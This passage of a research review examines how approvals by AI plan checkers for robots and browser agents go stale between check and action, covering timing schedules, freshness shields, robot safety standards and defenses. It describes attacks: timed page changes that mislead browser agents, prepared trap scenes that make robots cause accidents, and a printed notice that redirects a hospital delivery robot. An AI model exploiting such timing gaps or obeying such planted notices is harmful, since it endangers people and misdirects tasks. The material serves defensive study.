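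For placing the bowl on the plate, the age of the image mattered more. Even with a 50-millisecond delay, the continuous schedule uses newer images on average than the synchronous schedule does with no delay, because it never carries out five actions from one image. The continuous schedule raised success from 51.5% to 70.0% at a plate speed of 0.125 m/s. At 200 milliseconds, this advantage had nearly disappeared. Neither asynchronous schedule consistently restored the original success rate on the two more precise tasks.

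Running the model in the background can even lower the success rate. With a 250-millisecond delay and an almost stationary basket, both asynchronous schedules succeeded in 76.0% of trials, compared with 91.0% for the synchronous one. The robot was skipping the first five actions of each chunk and carrying out the next five, which the model had predicted further ahead.

Wen and colleagues also tested a real arm with a different model, MolmoAct2. The arm never failed with static targets. When it had to drop a small bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s, with a delay of 267 milliseconds, it succeeded in two of five trials on the synchronous schedule, four on the lazy one and all five on the continuous one. Five trials are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the schedules ranked in the same order as in the simulation.

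These experiments measure failed tasks, and a bowl missing a plate is much less harmful than a robot hitting a person. The targets also move steadily along smooth paths. The experiments show how quickly a correct movement can become wrong, but not how often people are injured or how often approvals expire in a home.

### Throwing away late actions

Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicVLA*, combined the continuous schedule with a small, fast model that they trained on moving objects. Their system computes a chunk in 0.226 seconds and controls the robot in steps of 0.04 seconds, so the chunk arrives about six steps late. (The rounded-down formula gives five, since 0.226 / 0.04 = 5.65.)

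Suppose the camera takes an image at step 100 and the model predicts actions for step 100 onward, but the predictions aren't ready until step 106. A simple controller would start with the action for step 100 and carry out every movement six steps late. DynamicVLA discards the actions for steps 100 to 105 and starts with the one for step 106. If the model takes longer, the system measures the longer delay and discards more actions.

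Xie and colleagues tested the discard rule and the continuous schedule separately in simulation. The model succeeded in 30.27% of trials with neither, 36.11% with the discard rule alone, 39.72% with the continuous schedule alone and 47.06% with both. Discarding late actions therefore helps even when the robot never stops to wait. The team also added both methods to existing models without retraining them. The success rate rose from 12.67% to 25.56% for SmolVLA, a fairly small model, but only from 11.06% to 15.89% for the slower π0.5.

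The discard rule ensures that the robot carries out each action at the time the model intended, but it doesn't check whether the object is where the model expected it to be. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that every action still rests on observations about six steps old. Observations that old may be good enough for a can rolling steadily across a table, because the model can work out the can's speed and aim ahead of it. Giving the model two images taken 0.08 seconds apart, instead of one, raised success from 38.22% to 47.06%.

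Prediction works less well when something interrupts the motion. DynamicVLA succeeded in 65.0% of trials with object speeds and friction outside its training range, but in 26.5% when the simulator pushed objects or made them collide. No model can infer a push from an image taken before it happened. A push is also physically harder to deal with, so the age of the image may not explain the whole difference.

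### Fresh images and old plans

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents a method that computes the next chunk of actions while the robot moves and joins it smoothly to the actions already under way. This prevents jerks when the robot switches chunks, but the new chunk is still based on an old image. When Xie and colleagues used the method with their system in place of the discard rule, the success rate was 39.83%, practically the same as the 39.72% without it.

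Another method, VLASH, estimates where the robot's own arm will be when the new chunk takes effect, using the commands the robot has already committed to. This calculation doesn't work for a plate that somebody else is moving, because the robot's commands don't determine where the plate goes.

A2C2, a method from Sendai and colleagues, adds a small network that uses the latest observation to adjust the next action in the chunk at every control step. Agouzoul compared it with the other methods in two simulators. In a set of two-dimensional physics tasks with a delay of eight steps, A2C2 solved more than 90%, whereas plain background execution solved fewer than 40%. In a set of robot-arm tasks with a delay of 20 steps, A2C2 solved about 58% and plain background execution solved 10 to 12%. The correction network took only about 7 milliseconds to run. *RAVEL* (2026) likewise found that computing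 actions faster improved success with moving objects, and that adding recent visual feedback improved it further.

Training can also prepare a model for delay. In tests of a system for humanoid robots, *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) found that background execution alone did slightly worse than stopping to compute. Using deliberately outdated information to train the part of the model that generates movements raised success rates by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points over background execution alone.

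All these methods improve how a robot carries out a movement, but they don't test whether it should still make that movement. Suppose the kitchen robot uses a vision-language-action model with step-by-step corrections to pick up the pot. If the cook nudges the pot sideways, the hand can follow it. But if the cook has swapped it for an identical pot of hot oil, the same corrections help the robot grasp the oil accurately. The image guiding the hand may be a tenth of a second old, while the snapshot used by the plan checker is 40 seconds old. Making the motor model ten times faster would barely change the snapshot's age.

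## How long does an approval stay valid?

The kitchen robot grasps the pot 40 seconds after its cameras took the snapshot used to approve the plan. Whether that is too long depends on how close the scene was to making the action unsafe when the robot observed it, and on how fast the scene can change. An approval to lift a sack of flour in a locked storeroom may stay valid for hours, while an approval to swing an arm near someone who is walking may last a second.

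Shraga and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for software that adjusts its own settings, and tested the rule in five simulators. Safety engineers use similar arithmetic to decide how close a person may come to a factory robot.

### Counting age in steps

Shraga and colleagues count an approval's age from the observation, in control steps:

K = ⌈Δ / T⌉,

where Δ is the time from the observation to the action, T is the length of one control step, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a delay of 2 seconds and steps of 0.25 seconds, K = 8. A delay of 2.1 seconds gives K = 9. Rounding down, as in the usual formula for late action chunks, would make the approval look newer than it is. The delay varies from one check to the next, so K does too.

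The expiry rate after K steps is a conditional probability:

R(K) = Pr[ g(a, s at step t + K) = 0 | the method approved a at step t, and g(a, s at step t) = 1 ].

As before, g is 1 when the action is acceptable. The part after the bar restricts the count to approvals that were correct when given. If there are 1,000 such approvals and 240 are wrong eight steps later, the expiry rate is 24%.

To estimate R(K), Shraga and colleagues recorded runs of each simulator. They used a fixed checker to label the action proposed at step t twice, first using the state at step t and then using the state recorded K steps later. This method needs few resources and is repeatable, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the system had really waited, because a real delay or rejection would have changed the later states.

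The checker applies a simple threshold in each of five simulators, none of which simulates a robot. In DeltaIoT, a network of wireless devices, an action is acceptable if packet loss is at most 0.10. In Simdex, which assigns jobs to servers, the average delay must be at most 5.0. The other three are mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs its own software faults; Switch, which changes between object-detection models as the load varies; and SimTune, which tunes a simulator of cloud computing.

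In the recordings, an approval's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is still valid. In mRUBiS, the checker's verdict on an action differed from its original verdict 16.5% of the time after one step and 32.7% after eight. In DeltaIoT, it differed about 48% of the time after one step, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, and hardly more often after eight. These figures include actions that were rejected at first and later judged correct, so they aren't the rate at which approvals expire. But they suggest that cutting the delay from eight steps to one would help a good deal in mRUBiS and very little in DeltaIoT.

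### Margin divided by speed

Suppose an action is acceptable as long as some measured quantity z stays at or below a limit θ. The margin at the time of check is m = θ − z. If z can change by at most b in one step, then after K steps it has moved by at most Kb. It cannot have crossed the limit as long as

Kb ≤ m, or K ≤ m / b.

The approval therefore holds for at least m/b steps, rounded down. If z must stay above a limit instead, the margin m is z − θ and the calculation is otherwise the same.

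Suppose a robot arm may move only while everyone is at least 1 meter away. If the nearest person is 3 meters away at the time of the check, the margin is 2 meters. If nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, the approval stays valid for 2 / 1.6 = 1.25 seconds. If the checker takes 2 seconds, the approval may have expired by the time the checker returns it.

The result is the same when counted in time steps of 0.25 seconds. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.4 meters per step, so with a 2-meter margin the approval lasts 2 / 0.4 = 5 steps, but the check takes eight. For the approval to last through the check, the margin would have to be 3.2 meters, so the person would have to start at least 4.2 meters away.

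The rule gives a guarantee only if b is an upper limit on the speed of change. It can also be very cautious, because it treats everyone 3 meters from a robot arm as if they were walking straight at it, when most people at that distance aren't.

### An average in place of a limit

In many systems nobody knows b. Shraga and colleagues' Freshness-Bounded Shield, a small program that sits between the checker and the action, replaces it with a running average of recent changes:

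v_t = 0.1 × |z_t − z_(t−1)| + 0.9 × v_(t−1).

The newest change counts for a tenth of the average, and each change's weight halves about every 6.6 steps. The shield estimates how much longer the approval will stay valid as m / v_t. A minimum value for v_t keeps the estimate from becoming infinite when nothing has moved, and a cap limits how long any approval can last.

An action goes ahead only if the checker approved it, the margin is positive and K is no larger than the estimate. Otherwise, the system carries out the fallback chosen for it. The shield doesn't call the checker again, so it adds almost no delay.

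However, the average is not an upper limit, so the guarantee no longer holds. Shraga and colleagues call the estimate a heuristic and note that an abrupt change can happen faster than it predicts. Suppose the person near the robot arm has been standing still 3 meters away and then walks toward it at 1.6 m/s. The table compares the shield's estimate, ignoring the cap, with the number of steps that remain before she is 1 meter away.

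| Steps since she began walking | Distance | Average change per step | Estimated steps left | Actual steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 m | 0.040 m | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.2 m | 0.076 m | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.8 m | 0.108 m | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.4 m | 0.138 m | 2 | 1 |

If the check takes eight steps, the shield would still accept an approval based on the second observation, half a second after she set off, even though she will be within 1 meter three steps later. It would reject an approval based on the third observation. The average responds slowly because it still includes all the time she spent standing still.

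An average can also make the shield too strict. If a quantity swings back and forth without getting closer to its limit, every swing raises v_t, and the shield rejects approvals that would have stayed valid.

### Results in five simulators

Shraga and colleagues compared the shield against having no freshness test and against two simpler versions, one using only the margin and the other only the recent movement. They ran each method with at least 30 random seeds per simulator. The table gives the percentage of correct approvals that had expired after eight steps.

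| Method | DeltaIoT | SimTune | mRUBiS | Switch | Simdex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freshness test | 24.0 | 24.7 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Recent movement only | 23.9 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Margin only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full shield | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The shield cut the expiry rate from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. The margin-only version had an even lower rate. But the rate counts only the approvals that a method lets through, so a method can keep it low by rejecting almost everything, including useful actions.

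For DeltaIoT, Shraga and colleagues also reported the average reward per run, which measures how well the network performed. It was −960 both with no freshness test and with the full shield. The margin-only version scored −1,050. Rejecting every approval beyond a fixed age, the simplest rule to build into a robot, scored lowest at −1,200. In this simulator, the margin was enough to prevent expiry, and adding the recent movement avoided the loss of performance.

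That comparison covers one simulator at one delay. Step lengths also differ between the simulators, so eight steps don't equal a fixed number of seconds. Shraga and colleagues exclude attackers from the study, and the states changed only through each system's normal operation.

The shield has also not yet been tested with a language model. In the main experiment, the fixed checker itself gave the approvals, so all of them were correct when given. In a separate test without the shield, four language models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini, approved or rejected actions in DeltaIoT. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were invalid eight steps later. Those models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and some of the invalid approvals were already wrong when given. The results therefore don't show how many bad approvals would get past the shield if a language model gave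 them.

A robot would also need a suitable fallback. Shraga and colleagues point out that doing nothing, or holding the last action, isn't automatically safe. Stopping can leave a hazard in place, for example when the robot is carrying a pot of hot oil.

### The distance a factory robot must keep

Factory safety engineers solve the same problem in reverse. They start with the time a robot needs to react and stop, then calculate the protective separation distance, which is how far away a person must be for the robot to stop before reaching them. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops so that the actual distance never falls below this value.

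The rule for this distance has recently moved. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, became part of the main standard for industrial robots in 2025. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, now sets the distance in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which is a binding part of the standard. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give the formula as

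S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

In one example, a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves toward them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to brake to a stop at 2.0 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
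| S_s | How far the robot moves while it brakes | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach before the sensor detects it | Included in a combined allowance | 0.33 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Same allowance | – |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Same allowance | – |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.90 m |

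At these speeds, the calculated limit is 1.9 meters, which is a better figure than the round 1 meter for the person 3 meters from the arm. The margin is then 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 meters, which the person and the robot close in 0.42 seconds at their combined speed of 2.6 m/s.

Yang and colleagues divide the reaction time into sensing, perception, model inference, communication and the start of the motor's response. Any model that must run before the robot can stop therefore adds to the distance, by 0.26 meters for every 0.1 seconds. A 2-second check would add 5.2 meters, for a total of 7.1 meters. With the kitchen robot's 32 seconds of planning and checking instead, the total would be about 85 meters. So a robot that shares a room with people needs a way to stop that is much faster than its language model.

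The calculation has to use the slowest response. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that general standards for safety-related control systems require reaction times to include worst-case software execution times. GPT-6 Astra's median delay of 31.9 seconds would therefore be the wrong number to use. Yang and colleagues add that meeting a deadline 99% of the time doesn't guarantee that the next response will meet it.

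### Where 1.6 m/s comes from

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards such as light curtains, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. ISO (2024) published the third edition in November 2024. Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025) gives its basic formula:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z.

Here K is the person's speed, not a number of steps. It is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. T is the time from when the sensor responds until the machine is safe. If engineers measure T, they use the highest of ten measurements. D_DS is how far a body part can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z covers other allowances, such as measurement error and fading brakes.

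The new edition of ISO 13855 also has a formula for moving hazards, which adds the distance the machine travels before it stops. However, ISO 10218-2 still cites the 2010 edition by date, so the older edition applies there. Both editions use the same walking speed.

Moving hazards are a particular problem for legged robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid may walk toward the light curtain while a person approaches from the other side, so the two speeds add up. The robot's stopping time also depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride. The study could therefore only use the worst stopping time it measured, and it does not present the resulting distance as certified.

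Even 1.6 m/s is an upper limit only under certain assumptions. ISO 13855 doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and its safeguards are meant for people aged 14 and over. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover household products, places open to the public or to adults who don't work there, or hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. Hot oil arguably belongs with those loads. The child in variant A falls outside both standards. If the child runs at 3 m/s, a 2-meter margin lasts 0.67 seconds instead of 1.25.

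Assuming a worst-case speed for a person can also make a robot very slow. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm working near a person for 15,000 seconds. A standard controller, which assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s, averaged 15% of the planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. Another controller used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest separation, and could steer the arm around the person. It completed 994 laps but strayed far from its planned path.

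Some of that improvement came from steering, so it doesn't measure the effect of the worst-case speed alone. Still, Parma and colleagues made a substitution similar to the one in the Freshness-Bounded Shield, replacing a fixed limit with measured movement. Their prediction covers only the time the arm needs to react and brake, and the controller updates it 500 times a second. If an estimate has to hold through a 2-second check, the person has far more time to do something unexpected.

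### A swapped pot has no margin

Both the shield and the separation distance need a number that moves toward a limit. In variant A, the distance between the child and the robot is such a number. In variant C, the distance between the chopping board and the pot could serve, but the robot would have to know in advance that this distance mattered.

Variant B has no comparable gradual change to measure. The pot on the counter holds cold water until the cook replaces it with a pot of hot oil at 20 seconds. At that moment, the binding of "pot_1" switches directly from the first pot to the second.

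An engineer could make the problem fit the formula by setting z to 0 for the right pot and 1 for the wrong one, with a limit of 0.5. The margin is then 0.5, but z can jump by 1 in any step, so the guaranteed lifetime is 0.5 steps, or zero whole steps. The shield would instead give the approval the longest lifetime its settings allow, because nobody has swapped the pot recently and the average change is therefore zero. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a meaningful margin on a single numerical scale.

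A partial substitute is to measure how soon anyone could reach the pot. If the nearest person has to walk 3 meters at 1.6 m/s, nobody can swap the pot for about 1.9 seconds. But the robot would have to track everyone in the room, and it would have no margin whenever someone stood at the counter, as cooks often do.

Without a margin, the best remaining estimate is a probability. If swaps happen at random at an average rate of λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length τ is

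1 − e^(−λτ).

If swaps happened once an hour on average, an invented figure, the chance of one during the 40 seconds before the grasp would be about 1.1%. Halving that time would roughly halve the chance, but the robot still could not tell from the approval's age whether a swap had occurred.

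## Can an attacker exploit the gap?

The estimate of 1.1% assumes that people swap pots at random, about once an hour. An attacker who wanted the robot to lift the hot oil would choose when to swap the pots. If the plan checker relies on the snapshot taken at 0 seconds, any swap between then and the grasp at 40 seconds would work.

Most experiments with deliberately timed changes involve software agents that operate web browsers or desktop computers. In the most similar robot experiments, researchers set up the hazard before the robot started. The hazard was visible to the robots' cameras, but the robots usually went ahead anyway.

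### An attacker who only moves things

The threat model here assumes an attacker in a room that people share with a robot, such as a guest in a kitchen or a visitor in a hospital. They can move things and see roughly when the robot acts, but they can't read or alter its software, its camera images or its user's instructions. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large AI models, classifies attacks partly by how much of the system the attacker can see, from nothing to everything. This attacker is near the bottom of that scale because they see only what the robot does.

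A person who can reach the kitchen counter can meet both of Bishop and Dilger's conditions for a binding flaw, because the robot leaves a gap between verifying its plan and executing it, and the person can change what a name refers to during that gap. On a Unix machine, making such a change requires an account with the right permissions.

The robot's movements also reveal its timing. In the kitchen errand, the robot starts driving at 32 seconds, which shows everyone in the room that it has finished planning. The grasp follows eight seconds later.

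An attacker could cause harm in two ways. With a timed change, the scene becomes dangerous after the cameras observe it but before the robot acts, so an approval that was correct when given no longer holds. With a prepared scene, the dangerous arrangement is already there during the check, so approving the action is a mistake from the start. Shortening the gap between check and use does not prevent that mistake.

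### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues tested timed changes on ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. Their attacker controls a web page but not the agent, its language model or the browser, and the page must keep working normally for human visitors. They built nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five real websites, such as Amazon's home page, that change without any attacker.

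| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit decides to buy | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

An agent that failed one case of a given type failed all the others of that type too. The change caused a failure in 125 of 140 combinations of agent and case, or 89%. Some of these failures are minor, such as reporting a price from a live stock-price page after the price has changed. Jiang and colleagues score only whether the change affected the agent's action, not how much damage would follow.

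The three agents that withstood layout changes select a button by its identifier in the page's code. If the button moves, the click still reaches it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails. The other seven click on screen coordinates, so they hit whatever is there when the click lands. One of those seven, Midscene, also reads the page's code, but this doesn't help because it still clicks by position.

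The kitchen robot resembles the agents that click on coordinates, because its gripper closes on whatever is at the position stored for "pot_1". Identifiers also did not protect the browser agents against data changes. When the ticket price rises, the "buy" button is still the right button, just as the original pot would still be the right pot if somebody poured hot oil into it.

### Validating the page before the click

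Jiang and colleagues built a defense that records changes to the page while the agent plans. Two monitoring functions in the browser report every relevant edit to the page's structure or text and every change in the size of a visible element. Immediately before the click, the software checks this record. If it is empty, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

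They added the defense to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if the change succeeded in any run. All 14 cases failed without the defense, and none failed with it. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect, because the agent still chose its action from an old observation. The defense added less than 0.05 seconds to each action.

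It doesn't close the gap completely. About 0.13 seconds remain between the final look at the record and the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. To estimate the remaining risk, Jiang and colleagues assume that planning takes a random time, equally likely to be anywhere between a and b seconds. The attacker schedules one change in advance and succeeds if it falls within the remaining window of length w. When w is shorter than b − a, the attacker's best possible chance is

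w / (b − a).

With w = 0.13 seconds and planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, this gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attacks succeeded less often. A change scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one scheduled at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000.

### Openings in ordinary tasks

Lilienthal and Hong asked how many everyday tasks leave room for a change at the wrong moment. To build their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, they started with 97 tasks in simulated banking, chat, travel and office software and kept the 66 that require at least two tool calls and weren't prompt-injection tests. They then checked each one by hand for a call that reads something, such as a calendar, followed by a call that relies on it being unchanged.

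They found this pattern in 56 of the 66 tasks (85%). They didn't attack any agents, so this is the share of tasks that give an attacker an opening, not the share in which an attack would succeed.

An automatic detector that used GPT-4o to label risky pairs of calls caught only 25% of the vulnerable tasks when run on the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% when run on the agent's own plans. The detector used only the tool descriptions, whereas the hand labels were also based on the user's request. Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.

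Merging pairs of calls worked better. It cut the average interval in the chat environment to 0.07 seconds but did not eliminate it. With all three defenses together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five.

Robot plans have the same structure. A robot looks at a shelf and later takes something from it, so a similar count would probably also show openings for an attacker in most household tasks. Merging steps would help robots less, because even if a robot looked at the pot and grasped it in a single skill, without consulting the language model in between, the arm would still need time to reach the pot.

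### From the web page to the kitchen

The low success rates against the browser defense depend on the attacker not knowing when planning ends. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption. It is reasonable for an attacker working through a web page, who can't observe the agent's computer, but it doesn't hold for someone watching a robot.

Suppose the kitchen robot looks at the pot again as its arm starts to reach, and the gripper closes 2 seconds later. Suppose also that an attacker standing nearby can judge the start of the reach to within half a second. Both figures are invented. Then w = 2 and b − a = 0.5. Because the window is longer than the attacker's uncertainty, a well-chosen moment always falls inside it, and the calculated chance of success is 100% instead of 2.6%.

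But the calculation treats a change as instantaneous. A web page can change almost instantly, but swapping a pot full of oil might take several seconds. That would fit easily into the original 40-second gap but probably not into a 2-second one, though leaning a chopping board against the pot might take only a second. An attacker in the kitchen also has to be physically present, usually gets one attempt at a time, and may be seen, while an attacker using a web page can try the same trick on every visitor.

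The browser defense can also rely on the browser to report changes in the page's code as they happen, whether or not they are visible. A robot in a kitchen has no such record and has to work out what changed from images and other sensor readings.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested a defense that depends mainly on appearance. The agents operate a desktop computer from screenshots and act an average of 6.5 seconds after each observation. Just before each click, the defense compared a new screenshot with the old one and checked the list of open windows. It caught all 180 attacks that used pop-ups or hidden windows, with no false alarms. When the attack placed an invisible layer over a web page, the two screenshots were identical and the defense caught almost nothing. The attacker could run programs on the victim's computer, which is far more access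 than a kitchen guest has to a robot. But a robot's camera has the same problem if a pot looks identical and only its contents are different.

Some software can avoid relying on appearance. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a payment safeguard that stores the recipient and amount the user approved, then compares them with the request about to leave the browser. It doesn't matter when or how the page changed, because the final request contains both. But a command to close a gripper at a certain position doesn't identify the pot or its contents.

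Even if a last-moment check detects every change, an attacker can use it to stop the robot. The browser defense cancels the action whenever it detects a relevant change, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless advertisements can trigger it. A robot with an equally strict rule might never finish a task in a busy kitchen, and anyone could stop it by repeatedly moving a spoon. Objects can also block a robot that has no such rule. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), carefully placed boxes prevented a real arm's motion planner from finding a path to its goal.

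### Changes during a robot's movement

The closest robot evidence on timed changes comes from simulation and involves no attacker. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten robot-control models on household-style tasks with blocks, drawers and similar objects. Each case ran three times: with no change, with a change already in place when the robot began an instruction, and with the same change made while the robot was moving. In the standard version, the mid-motion change came when the gripper was within 6 centimeters of its target, or earlier if the change was an obstacle.

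This design separates the effect of a different scene from the effect of the scene changing unexpectedly. Over 1,526 cases per model, the changes lowered success on the affected instruction by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. For physical changes, such as a moved target or a new obstacle, the timing made no detectable difference: success was 0.6 points lower when the change came during the movement, with a 95% interval from 2.2 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Changes to the camera view, lighting or other aspects of the scene's appearance lowered success less when they came mid-movement, because the robot had already made progress.

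These results do not rule out that an attacker could gain by waiting. In the kitchen, an attacker would wait so that the plan checker sees a safe-looking scene, but CALVIN-MAX has no checker that approves actions beforehand. The tested models also take new images as they work. Pakdamansavoji required that the task remain feasible after every change and measured whether the robot completed it, not whether anyone could have been hurt.

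Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment in which someone deliberately swapped objects between a plan check and a physical robot's execution of the plan, though other searches might find one. The case that such an attack would work rests on the software results, the long gaps in robot planning and the fact that people can move objects in a shared room, but how often it would succeed remains unmeasured.

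### Traps that the robot can see

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with prepared scenes on real robots. The attacker can rearrange objects already in the room before the robot starts, but can't bring in anything new or change the instruction, the model or the cameras.

One of their examples is very close to the leaning chopping board. A robot is told to clear a desk, and one of the objects on the desk is holding up something heavy. Moving the lower object makes the upper one fall. Liu and colleagues created three versions of each scene:

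- In the safe scene, the robot can carry out the task without side effects.
- In the trap scene, the same actions cause an accident.
- In the harmless rearrangement, the objects are also in unusual places, but the dangerous relation is missing. The heavy object might stand beside the lower one instead of on top of it.

Robots sometimes fail simply because a scene looks unfamiliar, and the harmless version is needed to check for this. If unfamiliarity were the cause, accidents would be common in both rearranged scenes.

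Liu and colleagues also checked that each trap needed the robot to set it off. They ran the simulation for 30 seconds without moving the robot and rejected any scene that collapsed by itself. Five volunteers then had to agree that the layout looked plausible. The final set had 143 scene templates in seven categories.

They tested four vision-language-action models and ACT, a smaller control model that also turns images into movements. In simulation, the robots caused an accident in 83.4% of trap scenes on average, compared with 0.6% of harmless rearrangements. They completed 87.1% of the safe scenes. For objects that support other objects, the category closest to variant C, the accident rate ranged from 85% to 95%.

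The models identified the right target object every time, but they evidently didn't account for what would happen when they moved it. In more than 90% of matched pairs, their first eight actions were identical in the safe and trap scenes. Ten volunteers did much better. They looked at images of 30 scenes and judged whether the proposed action was dangerous, with a balanced accuracy of 95.7%.

The physical trials gave similar results. Liu and colleagues tested three of the models on one task from each of the seven categories, with 20 trials per model, task and type of scene. The robots caused an accident in 82.4% of 420 trap trials and 1.2% of 420 harmless rearrangements. They completed only 59.0% of the safe scenes, so they often failed even without an attacker. But general clumsiness can't explain the accidents in the traps, because accidents were so rare in the harmless rearrangements.

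The robots' cameras observed the rearranged objects in these scenes from the beginning, and in the simulated scenes the target also had to be clearly visible. Up-to-date observations alone therefore didn't prevent the failures. In variant C, a new photograph at 39 seconds would show the chopping board leaning on the pot, but a robot like these would probably lift the pot anyway.

The experiment is a limited test of what an attacker could do. A few categories, such as dropping a bottle after a shallow grasp, depend as much on how the robot moves as on where the objects are. The five models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may reason better about physical consequences. The tested models also acted without a separate plan checker, so the results don't show how often a good checker would have approved the same actions.

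Sometimes an attacker wouldn't need to move an object. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a physical humanoid robot collide by giving it an ordinary extra errand that left it in a position where its safety software could no longer protect it.

### A guard that predicts the accident

Liu and colleagues also built a defense. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that interprets images and text, on examples from their scenes. Before a potentially irreversible action, the model receives the current image and a description of the action, then predicts whether an accident will follow. If it predicts one, the system blocks the action and prompts the robot to plan again.

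In simulation, the guard cut the average accident rate from 83.4% to 7.2%. It also blocked some harmless work.

| Control model | Accidents in traps, no guard | Accidents in traps, with guard | Safe tasks completed, no guard | Safe tasks completed, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 10.0% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 92.9% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 86.4% |
| RT-2 | 81.4% | 8.6% | 84.3% | 80.0% |
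| ACT | 84.3% | 7.9% | 85.7% | 82.1% |
| RDT | 78.6% | 5.0% | 88.6% | 84.3% |
| Average | 83.4% | 7.2% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training the guard on these hazards reduced accidents. In tests on two of the control models, the trained guard let through accidents in 7.1% of traps, compared with 20.3% for the same Qwen model without this training but with a prompt to reason about safety. The untrained model also blocked more useful work, with 67.2% of safe tasks completed, compared with 81.8% with the trained guard.

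On the physical robots, the guard reduced accidents from 82.4% to 19.5% of trap trials. Overall success in safe scenes barely changed, though for one model, RDT, it fell from 55.7% to 50.0%. The guard was weakest when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, and the robots still hit the obstacle in 35% to 50% of those trials.

An attacker might also choose a kind of trap that was not in the guard's training data. To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 invent new hazards without showing it their categories or training data. They kept two: an object that falls when the robot opens a drawer and an object in the path of a door. The guard reduced accidents from 84.2% to 24.2% of trials, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 63.3% to 55.8%. This is encouraging, but the door task resembles a category in the training data, so the experiment only partly tests unfamiliar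 hazards.

The reported figures also don't show whether a robot finds a safe way to finish the job after the guard intervenes. They cover accidents in trap scenes and completed tasks in safe scenes, so a robot that stopped in every trap scene would have an accident rate of zero.

The guard's approvals can also become outdated. The guard takes about 0.16 seconds to judge an image, but the approved action may last much longer. Liu and colleagues placed every object before the run, so their trials don't test whether the guard would catch a trap that someone sets after it has taken its image. Catching such a trap would take a recent enough image as well as a correct interpretation of it.

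### A notice that changes the destination

An attacker can misuse a robot without making any of its movements dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that has to carry a package of medicine from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103.

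The notice could be genuine, out of date or malicious. If the language model accepts it, the robot drives safely along a clear corridor and delivers the package to the wrong station. A safety checker that looks for collisions, excessive speed or dangerous places would not flag this. Station 101 may still be open and the route to it clear, so the original approval may still be valid. The error comes from the new observation itself, and looking around more often would give the robot more chances to read the notice.

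AuthGuard-R addresses this by separating the authority to change a task from the information the robot uses to carry it out. Before the robot leaves, software turns the user's request into a structured record of the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the destination, the time limit and other restrictions. The user confirms the record and signs it with a cryptographic key, so any later change invalidates the signature.

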